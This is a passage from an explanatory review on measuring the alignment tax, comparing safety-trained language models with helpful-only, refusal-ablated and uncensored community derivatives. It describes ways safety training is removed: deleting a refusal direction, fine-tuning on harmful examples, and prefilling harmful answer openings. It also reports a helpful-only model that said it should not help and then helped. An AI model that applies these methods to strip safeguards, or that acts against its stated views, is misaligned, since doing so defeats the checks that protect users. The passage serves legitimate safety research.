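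Anthropic also tested the helpful-only Mythos 5 in about 1,450 simulated situations and compared its conduct with the final model's. Like the final model, the helpful-only version rarely did anything harmful on its own initiative. The clearest differences were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It would acknowledge that an AI should not help with a request and then help. That view could be left over from safety training, or it could come from the rest of Claude's post-training, which aims to give the model a particular set of values and may have no separate safety part to leave out.

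A helpful-only model that never had safety training still differs from a model whose developer merely left out the safety data, because the latter can pick up some caution elsewhere, as the Tülu 3 model did. A model that never refuses has probably been trained to comply, and that training can have its own effects, such as the slight misalignment of OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that this misalignment rose to as much as three times its earlier level after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on harmless data written by people. The researchers did not investigate why, and do not know whether other models would react the same way. But the result is a reason not to treat a helpful-only model as a neutral starting point to which safety training adds something.

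Helpful-only models would give better estimates of the alignment tax than public stripped models if companies published how they compare with the final models. Anthropic says it did not directly compare the performance of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the final model's, though it expected their abilities in risky areas to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot, so a difference in scores could partly reflect the final model's additional training. A clean test would require two versions with the same amount of ordinary training.

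Companies have a good reason to keep these models private, since a capable model that never refuses would help anyone who asked. Zhao and Dong made Jinx because researchers outside the companies had no helpful-only models to work with. But Jinx is a variant of other developers' open-weight models, so it retains whatever effects their training had. Nikolić and colleagues ask the leading companies to give researchers access to unaligned versions. Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators access, but for its own risk assessments.

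A company could estimate the alignment tax without sharing a dangerous model by running ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks on the model before and after safety training and publishing both scores. Bowen and colleagues make a similar proposal for dangerous capabilities, which would require companies to disclose the risks a model poses before safety measures are applied. They surveyed companies' safety reports in 2025 and found that these rarely included results from both before and after those measures.

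## What remains of post-training when the refusals are gone

Safety training can affect not only whether a model refuses harmful requests but also how it represents them, how often it adds warnings and how it words its answers. Developers can also build safety measures into pretraining, and these need not involve refusals. Refusal ablation targets only the refusals, and often leaves some of them in place. The other effects stay in the stripped model unless the edit happens to disturb them.

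### Recognising harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represented refusal or harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of separate signals for the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it. When the models mistakenly answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one, the activations at the end of the instruction tended to group by how harmful the instruction was, while those at the end of the template tended to group by whether the model refused.

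Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They took harmless instructions, added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift makes a model decline ordinary harmless requests.

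This test has a weakness because "No" is also a word of refusal. In the comments on their LessWrong post of the same name, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may only make the model produce words of refusal. If so, deleting it would remove those words without changing the model's assessment of the request. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

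The harmfulness and refusal signals overlap in parts of the network. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both signals in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, their directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. Deleting the refusal direction at every layer could therefore remove some of the harmfulness signal too. *HARC* also found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal at first, but it reappeared once the model was writing the harmful answer.

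*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that a stripped model still contains part of its safety training. The researchers fine-tuned six released chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut refusals from over 90 percent to at most 6 percent. Before the fine-tuning, they had trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's activations. On the stripped models, the classifier scored between 0.750 and 0.995 at ranking the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

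But base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well. Three of them scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models made from them. Most of this ability evidently comes from pretraining, so a model that never had safety training would have it too. A classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84, so vocabulary alone explains much of the separation.

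Stripping also changed the signal. Fine-tuning shifted all the scores, so with its original cut-off the classifier was right at most 60 percent of the time in 49 of 72 tests. The stripped models still kept an ordering that they shared with the base models.

### Behaviour that training bypasses

Safety training can also leave an unwanted ability in place and prevent the model from using it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) demonstrated this in an early study that used direct preference optimization to make a language model less toxic. The researchers trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts to prefer the non-toxic ones. The parts of the network that produced toxic language remained, but training added a small offset, spread over many layers, that steered the activations away from them. The researchers could reactivate these parts and make the model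 toxic again.

This kind of result shows that the toxic ability was still in the model. People often cite it as evidence that removing safeguards recovers the original model, but the ability can be reactivated without removing the offset, which can stay in the weights and affect other text that passes through the same layers. If the offset hurts performance on ordinary tasks, it may continue to do so in the stripped model. The evidence for such mechanisms is also narrow. *EvalSafetyGap* calls them hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

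To find what harmful fine-tuning had left of the refusal mechanism, Lee and colleagues ran an original model and its stripped version on the same text, and replaced the stripped version's activations at one layer with the original's. When that layer was deep enough, the stripped version refused again, even though the layers above still contained the changes from fine-tuning. Those layers could still turn the original activations into a refusal, but the fine-tuning had mostly stopped the lower layers from producing those activations.

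The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with the lower 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers frozen. The model again refused almost nothing, but they could now restore refusal at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Two stripped models can therefore refuse equally rarely but differ in which parts of the network have changed. A refusal rate near zero isn't enough to determine how much of the earlier training is still active, or where.

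### Warnings, tone and other habits

Disclaimers are the clearest example of a safety behaviour that outlasts refusal. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases describe violent and sexual offences, and a model that adds a warning to a translated ruling has made a mistake, because the original doesn't contain one. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate and summarise 100 unusually severe passages from the court's published rulings in four languages. Three other language models judged the answers.

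Refusal ablation cut Llama-3.3-70B's refusals from 6.8 percent to zero, but its disclaimers only from 7.9 to 5.1 percent. The actual fall in disclaimers may have been smaller, because the paper also gives separate rates for the unedited model, 3.7 percent of summaries and 9.4 percent of translations, which average about 6.6 percent, not 7.9. Some of the remaining disclaimers may be new, though, since the edited model answered requests that the original had refused.

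Refusing and adding disclaimers were only loosely connected in other models in the study. Gemma 4 31B refused at most 0.2 percent of the requests but added disclaimers to 26.5 percent of its translations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 14.7 percent of the requests for summaries and never added a disclaimer. Llama refused most often when translating into French and added disclaimers most often when translating into English.

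Instructions also affected refusals and disclaimers differently. Telling Llama in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals on a sample of difficult requests. A longer prompt that explicitly permitted sensitive material mainly reduced disclaimers. The tests used some of the worst passages in the court's records, so these rates don't describe its everyday work. The judges also agreed less about disclaimers than about refusals.

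Lee and colleagues also found warnings after harmful fine-tuning. When they blocked changes to the layers they had identified, 30 percent of the six models' answers to harmful requests counted as safe without being recognisable refusals, compared with 7 percent after unrestricted fine-tuning. About two thirds of these answers contained an explicit legal or ethical warning.

Disclaimers that remain after safety training is stripped can hide part of the alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses to safety training. If a test penalises additions to a translation, the released model loses marks for its disclaimers, and the stripped model loses marks for any that remain. The difference between their scores reflects only the disclaimers that stripping removed, but a model that never had safety training might have added none.

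Tone and length are harder to attribute to safety training. The stripped models that Fafuła tested wrote at greater length about their own decisions and used fewer words expressing uncertainty, so refusal ablation changes style. But the new style is not necessarily the one the model would have had without safety training.

Much of a chat model's manner comes from preference training, and most of that has nothing to do with safety. About a tenth of the preference prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct were safety prompts. A model trained without them would have learned the same habits from the rest. One of those habits may be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that sycophancy varies with the preference data, among other things. So if a stripped model flatters its users, the flattery may not be left over from safety training.

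*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study in which a bias that depended on the script of the text survived refusal ablation. This shows that ablation can leave biases in place, but the bias could have come from pretraining or ordinary post-training rather than safety training. A remaining effect counts as part of the alignment tax only if safety training caused it and it lowers performance.

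### Safety measures in pretraining

A developer can also make a model safer by leaving dangerous information out of its pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of terms associated with hazardous biology and sent any document that contained at least two of them to a second filter. In the strictest version, they skipped the second filter and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4 percent of the main pretraining set. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

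The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse. They also withstood as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text to teach them this material, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

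Removing refusals cannot restore knowledge that a model never had. If a developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, the released model and a version stripped of its refusals could get the same score on a test of that subject, even though a model trained on unfiltered data would score far higher. The developer intended this loss of capability, so it means the filtering worked.

Adding material to the pretraining data can have a lasting effect too. *Alignment Pretraining* compares models of the same size pretrained on ordinary web text, some with added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned option in thousands of short scenarios. The model pretrained on ordinary text alone chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time,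 and the model with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time.

Most of this difference remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished models chose the misaligned option 34 and 9 percent of the time, respectively. This tendency does not depend on refusing, since the model always picks one of two actions, so there is no particular reason to expect an edit that removes refusals to reverse it.

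The added documents may have reduced capability slightly. Across seven benchmarks, the post-trained model without them averaged 49 percent, the version trained on them throughout pretraining averaged 45, and two versions trained on them only near the end averaged 47. The largest losses were 11 points each on ARC-Easy (school science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), both in the version trained on the documents throughout. The order of the data also changed in that version, which could have affected its scores. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how much two runs on the same data would have differed.

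Safety measures in pretraining may affect whether refusal ablation works. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The safety pretraining used a filter that kept only safe text, unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful material, and examples of refusals. The researchers applied refusal ablation to each version, then gave the original and edited models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

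The version with every ingredient refused most of the harmful prompts before and after the edit. The version with only the filter and the rewritten passages refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but lost many of those refusals after it. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining the ingredients spreads safety information over more of the model's activations, so deleting one direction removes less of it.

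A weak edit could also explain part of this resistance. Qwen3 lost no refusals in the same study, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Qwen3-8B. Agnihotri and colleagues describe subtracting the harmful prompts' average activation from the activations of those prompts, and doing the same for the harmless prompts, before looking for a direction. That removes the difference between the averages, which other studies use to find the refusal direction. The edit reduced refusals in several models, but a better one might have overcome the full set of safety measures too.

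### The argument that safety training is shallow

If safety training changes very little in a model, little can remain once the refusals are gone. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) is the main support for the view that it changes little. The paper compares the probabilities that a chat model and its base model assigned to each successive token of harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

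The first few words of an answer strongly affected the rest of it. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of harmful requests. Forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1 percent, without any safety training. When the chat models were given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, they often continued it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six updates, and changed its predictions for the first few tokens the most.

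Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example refusals seldom begin with a harmful answer and then break it off, so the model gets little practice in stopping halfway. Learning to open with a refusal achieves most of what the training rewards. A stripped model may therefore write much the same harmful text as a model that never had safety training.

These measurements cover only the model's answers to harmful requests, so they don't show how safety training changed its weights or affected its mathematics, programming or long reasoning. The model uses the same weights to begin a refusal and to write the fortieth line of a program, so training aimed only at the first few words of an answer can still disturb other skills. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the alignment tax to this kind of interference. In Young's experiments, how much an edit changed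 the first token of an answer did not predict how much capability the model lost.

Safety training isn't always so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly, on average over three models, when the examples were presented in stages. A model's activations can also contain signs of harm that don't show in its behaviour. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart by the model's activations as the answers get longer.

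A second argument is that models drift back toward their pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity and explains it through data compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so how much it can compress a dataset measures how well it has learned that data. When further training disturbs the model, it tends to keep what it learned from large datasets and lose what it learned from small ones. Pretraining datasets are far larger than safety datasets. In experiments, the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

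*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that, under the theory, models with more alignment training behave better at first but deteriorate faster when someone fine-tunes them on bad examples. A quick loss of refusals is therefore weak evidence that the developer did little safety training.

Elasticity makes it plausible that an uncensored fine-tune loses more than its refusals. But the drift is toward the pretrained model, whereas a model that never had safety training would still have had all of the ordinary post-training. That post-training also uses little data compared with pretraining, so an effect that erases safety training for that reason should erase some of the instruction tuning too. If developers put safety material into pretraining, the drift could preserve its effects. The theory also concerns models that undergo more training, while refusal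 ablation deletes a direction without any. The researchers had not tested elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and alignment, and their theory rests on an assumption about how the data is distributed.

### Costs missing from the gap

The remaining effects of safety training are present in both the released model and the stripped one, so subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels those effects out. The models from *Alignment Pretraining* show how large the resulting error could be. The model trained with the added documents averaged 45 percent, and the one trained without them averaged 49. Suppose a developer released the first model, and someone removed its refusals without changing any of its benchmark answers. The stripped model would also average 45 percent, so the gap between it and the released model would be zero, even though the tax would be four points if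 the documents caused the whole difference.

If the effects of safety training that remain after stripping reduce the model's capability, the observed gap between the stripped model and the safety-trained one understates the alignment tax by the amount of that reduction. If they improve its capability, the gap overstates the tax, because the stripped model keeps a benefit that a model that never had safety training would lack.

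## Models published by the community: other data, other templates and selective publication

Someone who downloads a derivative model from Hugging Face usually doesn't know exactly what changed, whereas a researcher who performs refusal ablation on a released model does. The derivative's maker chose the starting model, the training data, the chat template and the version to upload, and somebody else may have compressed the result afterwards. Published derivatives are therefore observational data, like the records of patients who picked their own treatment. All of these choices can change a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to safety. They enter the gap equation through E, the effect of added training and templates, and S, the effect of selection.

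### Hartford's retrained models

Eric Hartford's 2023 uncensored models came closer to the counterfactual model than most later derivatives, because Hartford retrained LLaMA instead of editing a finished chat model. Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible from the WizardLM data and otherwise followed the original training procedure closely. Cognitive Computations described the aim of one of these models as a WizardLM without built-in alignment, to which others could add whatever alignment they wanted.

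In principle, this is the same process without the safety training, but the filter also removed much that had nothing to do with safety. Willison compared the two datasets and found that the filter had cut 70,000 examples to 54,974, a loss of 21 percent. It dropped any answer that contained a phrase from a long list, which included "I'm sorry," and "respectful". One of the lost examples asked for the most frequent digit in a text but did not include the text, so the answer appropriately apologised and asked for it.

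A comparison between WizardLM and Hartford's version therefore measures the effect of removing 15,026 assorted examples, and nobody has counted how many of them concerned safety. The filter also left some of the original caution, because the remaining answers came from a model that OpenAI had trained for safety and the filter could catch only caution that used one of the listed phrases.

The base model can differ too. The page for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* describes a retraining of WizardLM-13B-V1.0 on filtered data, but the new model's name refers to Llama 2. If the original used the first LLaMA, as the earlier WizardLM did, a comparison of the two would include the improvement in Meta's pretraining between LLaMA and Llama 2. The same page says that no model is "truly uncensored", because LLaMA already has ethical leanings before any fine-tuning.

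### When the filter improves the data

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) made the strongest early claim that safety examples harm a model, in *The Poison of Alignment*. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conversations from their own chat app merged with a public dataset. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same data without what they called aligned answers, mostly replies that withheld the information the user wanted. They tested both copies on MMLU, BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), HumanEval and DROP (reading comprehension).

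| Test | Llama 2 before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with aligned answers | Fine-tuned without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

This design avoids the main weaknesses of a stripped model, since neither copy went through an edit. The gain of 3.7 points on MMLU is also too large to be sampling noise on a test with almost 16,000 questions. (The gain on HumanEval amounts to five problems.)

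But the filter removed about a third of the data, and Bekbayev and colleagues had no control that removed a random third. They observed that most of the aligned answers contained little information and that many of the prompts were not inappropriate. Training on uninformative answers is unhelpful on any subject, so the gain could come from better data rather than less safety training.

Shorter training may also have helped the model fine-tuned on two thirds of the data. The researchers used a single pass because further passes made the models worse, and that pass was a third shorter for this model. Both fine-tuned models scored below the untouched Llama 2 on HumanEval and DROP, so the fine-tuning evidently did some harm on those tests, and it did less harm to the model that was trained less. By contrast, the Tülu 3 team, which used purpose-written safety data, saw its average score fall slightly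 when it left that data out.

### Repair training after refusal ablation

Some makers train an ablated model further to restore what the edit damaged. One example is *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, whose page gives scores for each step. The maker started from Daredevil-8B, a community model in the Llama 3 family, applied refusal ablation, and then ran one pass of direct preference optimization on a general dataset of about 40,000 examples.

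| Model | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 | 51.34 |
| Daredevil-8B | 44.13 | 73.52 | 59.05 | 46.77 | 55.87 |
| After ablation | 43.29 | 73.33 | 57.47 | 46.17 | 55.06 |
| After repair training | 43.73 | 73.60 | 59.36 | 46.80 | 55.87 |

The finished model beats Meta's official chat model by 4.5 points, but Daredevil-8B had the same lead before anyone removed its refusals. Ablation then lowered the score by 0.8 points and the new training raised it by 0.8, so the lead doesn't measure the alignment tax on Llama 3.

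The maker concludes that the training recovered the loss. The average score did recover, but the individual tests recovered unevenly. AGIEval, a set of exam questions, regained only about half of its loss, while TruthfulQA finished slightly above its starting point. The new training probably taught the model some things that Daredevil-8B had never learned, which offset damage that remained. The maker could have measured this effect by giving the same training to the unedited Daredevil-8B. If that model had also gained 0.8 points, the repaired model would still be 0.8 points behind it. When makers follow an edit with repair training, D and E can cancel in the published score, making the edit look harmless.

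### New examples and stronger teachers

New training can shift individual scores much further than this. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a practitioner's comparison from July 2026, covers 23 derivatives of a small reasoning model from Google. Nobody has reviewed it, and it contains some slips, but it reports the same tests for every model. Four of the 23 had been substantially fine-tuned. Two were trained on the written reasoning of stronger models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two combined refusal ablation with further training, in one case on role-play.

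| Model | Harmful requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | HellaSwag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Gemma 4 E4B | 30.8 | 87.0 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| Trained on Claude's reasoning | 40.0 | 69.8 | 31.6 | 63.0 |
| Trained on Gemini's reasoning | 34.5 | 83.3 | 41.2 | 62.2 |
| Ablation and role-play training | 95.5 | 80.2 | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Ablation and other training | 94.8 | 60.4 | 32.8 | 65.1 |

All figures are percentages. The original answered so many of the 400 harmful requests because a quarter of them asked for copyrighted text, which it always supplied.

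Training this Gemma derivative on 2,300 samples of reasoning from Claude, a stronger model, lowered its scores by 17 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and 12 on MMLU-Pro. Abliterlitics suggests that the new examples overwrote Gemma's own way of reasoning. Anyone who mistook the derivative for a model that had only had its refusals removed would wrongly blame that removal for the lower scores.

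On HellaSwag, the test of common sense, the same four models gained between 4.2 and 7.2 points. The extra training raised their scores, whether or not they lost their refusals. The role-play model gained 5.6 points, and the two models trained on Claude's and Gemini's reasoning gained almost as much while keeping most of their refusals. None of the other 19 derivatives gained more than 0.2 points, including those that answered nearly every harmful request. Someone who compared only the role-play model with the original might wrongly conclude that safety training had dulled Gemma's common sense.

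### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat model receives a conversation as a single string of text. A chat template adds markers around each turn to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. The developer trains the model with one template and usually publishes that template in a file alongside the weights. Anyone who makes a derivative can edit that file, replace it or forget to include it.

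The template also changes the form of a benchmark question. The documentation for a common testing program, lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, gives an example from a science test. With the template on, the program turns the worked examples before a question into a conversation in which the user asks each one and the assistant replies with the correct letter. The tester can also add a system prompt, such as one telling the model to select the correct option for each question. With the template off, the model receives the same questions without the markers it was trained with.

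Changing only the template can lower a model's score by about a third. *CaLLM* (2026) tested Gemma 3 on a collection of tasks called TRACE-8, first with a template borrowed from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and then with Gemma's own, keeping every other setting the same. The average score fell from 0.31 with the Alpaca template to 0.21 with Gemma's own. The largest drops came on tasks that require a fixed form of output, such as code. On a second collection of tasks, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but only because gains on classification tasks offset losses on tasks that require longer writing.

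Using a model's native template improves its results in some tests and worsens them in others. In the résumé-screening experiment in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), switching from plain text to the native template raised the validity score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.622 to 0.781 and that of Gemma-2-2B from 0.287 to 0.576. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports a loss of 5.5 to 6.0 points on factual questions when the template was missing. With Llama 3.1, building the template in two pieces inserted some markers twice and lowered the score by another 1.5 points. But on the mathematics problems in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the native template lowered the accuracy of all six models. The effect of prompt wording is just as unpredictable. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*,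 changes in prompt design raised accuracy on some kinds of task and lowered it on others, by five to nine points.

A public leaderboard can mix these settings without showing it. In 2024, Etherll complained in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation* that a modified Qwen model had lost much of its score when Hugging Face retested it with its chat template. The leaderboard's staff replied that a model with a template should use it, and that the leaderboard counted only the most recent run and did not yet distinguish runs with a template from runs without one. Two models' scores could therefore reflect different settings, and a derivative could change rank without any change in its weights.

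Abliterlitics reports a worse fault. The usual template for Gemma 4 opened a section for the model's private reasoning and never closed it. Multiple-choice tests therefore measured the probability of each answer at a point where the model would normally be generating its reasoning, which lowered every score by about 25 points. Abliterlitics repeated the affected runs with a corrected setting. If the original model had been tested with the faulty setting and a derivative with the corrected one, the derivative would have appeared to score about 25 points higher. Fafuła caught a similar problem only by reading the exact text that reached each model.

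### Compressed copies and the software that runs them

Many users run a quantised copy of a model rather than the weights its maker uploaded. Such a copy is compressed by storing each weight with less precision, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, but only 24 percent of the people who make uncensored models also publish compressed copies. The person who removed the refusals therefore seldom chose the copy's level of precision.

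Compressing a model by rounding its weights can by itself lower its scores, and Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that the effect varies with the task and the software used. Comparing a released model at full precision with a compressed derivative therefore mixes the loss from rounding with any damage from the edit. Compressing both models is safer, but only if the same program is used for both, as Fafuła's pilot study showed.

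Even identical weights can produce different scores. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues, who ran one reasoning model on five inference engines (the programs that execute a model) with the same prompts, precision and hardware. The model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* concludes more generally that differences in set-up and access make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark.

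Scores also depend on the rule used to find the answer in the model's text. Verma generated one set of answers from Qwen3-8B and scored it with three rules, which gave accuracies from 54.6 to 90.4 percent. The choice of rule affects derivatives unequally, because further training can change how a model lays out its answers. The Gemma derivative's score of 60.4 percent on GSM8K came from a rule that required a particular marker before the final number. Under a rule that accepted the last number in the answer, the derivative scored 81.0 percent, while the original rose only from 87.0 to 88.0. About three quarters of the derivative's apparent loss in mathematics was therefore due to formatting.

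### Who makes and copies uncensored models

A comparison of many derivatives may still depend on the work of a few people. According to the summary in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models in 2025 and found that the top 5 percent of producers made 60 percent of them. The models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests on average, so many still refused a substantial share.

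*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al.) identifies 11,598 uncensored models. Lin and colleagues could not test hundreds of thousands of models one by one, so they started with 1,218 that they already knew to be uncensored and inferred the status of the rest from published information about which models and datasets they came from. They then picked 84 at random and confirmed that all of them were uncensored, which makes an error rate above about 3.5 percent unlikely.

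However, not every uncensored model has had safety training removed. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with more than 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that its developer released without moderation, so nobody had removed anything from it. The total therefore includes models that provide no evidence about the effects of stripping safety training.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by 10a Labs, distinguishes people who remove refusals from those who copy the results. It identifies at least 1,055 makers. Of these, 61 percent published only one model, while 22 makers published 31 percent of the 3,471 originals. Copying is even more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. A language model sorted the repositories into these categories and nobody checked its accuracy, so the percentages are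 approximate.

One publisher, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, or between 5 and 6 percent. Other people turned these into about 1,800 compressed copies, or 22 percent of the total. Fafuła and the LessWrong tester both used this publisher's edits, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence about refusal ablation in general than if they had used edits by unrelated publishers. Production has also become more uniform. One automated tool appeared in November 2025 and accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, while monthly output rose from about 89 models to about 338.

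### How selection raises a score

Makers often try several versions of an edit and upload the one they like best. How much this inflates a benchmark score depends on how they choose. If they pick the version with the highest GSM8K score, that score will tend to be partly luck. If they pick the version with the fewest refusals and the smallest change in the first token, as Young's search did, the inflation should be small, because first-token changes hardly predicted capability among Young's models.

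Publishers then decide whether to upload the model and which results to display, and they have more chances to claim first place when they can choose among several tests. For example, the page for NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated advertises it as the best uncensored model of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard by MMLU score, one of six tests for which the page lists leaderboard results.

Users also select models when they choose which ones to download and sort leaderboards to show the top models first. They also influence which models get compressed copies. The account that made 36 percent of those copies takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions. A derivative that nobody requests may never reach people who can run only compressed models.

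Choosing by score can create an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose that 20 derivatives are all exactly as good at mathematics as the original, and that someone tests each on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. If a model solves 87 percent of such problems, the standard error of its score is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,319) = 0.93 percentage points

The difference between two such scores, if their errors are independent, has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 1.3 points. With n measured changes that follow a normal distribution around zero, the expected value of the largest is

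E(best) = σ × mₙ

where σ is the standard deviation and mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, mₙ is 1.87, so the best derivative should show a gain of about 2.4 points.

| Derivatives tested | mₙ | Expected best change, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.16 | +1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | +2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +4.2 |

The chance that at least one of the 20 gains two points or more is about 72 percent. The winner's expected gain on a new set of problems would be zero.

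The figure of 1.3 points is only a rough guide. A derivative and its original answer the same problems and mostly get the same ones right, so some of the random error cancels when their scores are compared. If exactly one of the two is right on 8 percent of the problems, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 points and the expected best result among 20 derivatives falls to +1.5 points. Differences between edits, including those caused by the random seed, raise the standard deviation again. The calculation also assumes that 20 separate derivatives are compared with 20 separate measurements of the original, and real comparisons seldom meet either condition.

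### The 23 derivatives of Gemma 4 E4B

The comparison by Abliterlitics allows a check against real uploads, but it is unreviewed, so its figures warrant some caution. For example, the number of derivatives that beat the original on GSM8K is 15 in its text but 16 in its table. The best derivative gained 2.0 points and the worst lost 26.5. Under the simple calculation, the best of 20 equally good models would be expected to gain slightly more than 2.0 points by chance alone, so this gain by itself is not evidence of an alignment tax.

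Among the other results, the four derivatives with substantial fine-tuning and three with very heavy edits lost between 3.6 and 26.5 points. The remaining 16 all gained, by 0.95 points on average. This pattern is harder to dismiss, because independent chance would have put about half of those 16 below the original.

But chance did not affect each comparison independently, because Abliterlitics compared every derivative with the same single score for the original. If the original happened to solve 12 fewer problems than it typically would, every derivative would appear to gain almost a percentage point. Two of the 23 uploads have bit-for-bit identical weights, yet one solved six more GSM8K problems than the other. The likely cause, which Verma documents, is that small changes in how the software carries out a calculation can alter the generated text even when the weights and prompts stay the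 same.

The 16 scores average +0.95, with a standard deviation of only about 0.55 points. The expected best of 16 such scores is +1.9, very close to the +2.0 observed. The top derivative therefore seems more likely to have scored highest by chance among similar models than to be a better model.

The shared gain could still be real. Two of the 16 derivatives kept almost all the refusals and gained only 0.2 points each, while the other 14 averaged 1.1. However, the one derivative that answered every harmful request also gained only 0.2. Abliterlitics suggests that removing refusals improves mathematics by shortening the model's reasoning, but the published lengths of the GSM8K answers give little support to this. Eight of the 16 wrote longer answers than the original, including the one with the largest gain. Running the original several times would be the easiest way to find out whether the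 gain is real.

The choice of test matters more than any of these factors. On GSM8K, 16 of the 23 derivatives beat the original. On IFEval, the best derivative only equalled it. On the single-answer form of TruthfulQA, all 23 scored lower, in line with the losses that Arditi and colleagues found. A publisher could truthfully advertise a gain in mathematics and omit the other two results.

### Failed derivatives that people publish and download

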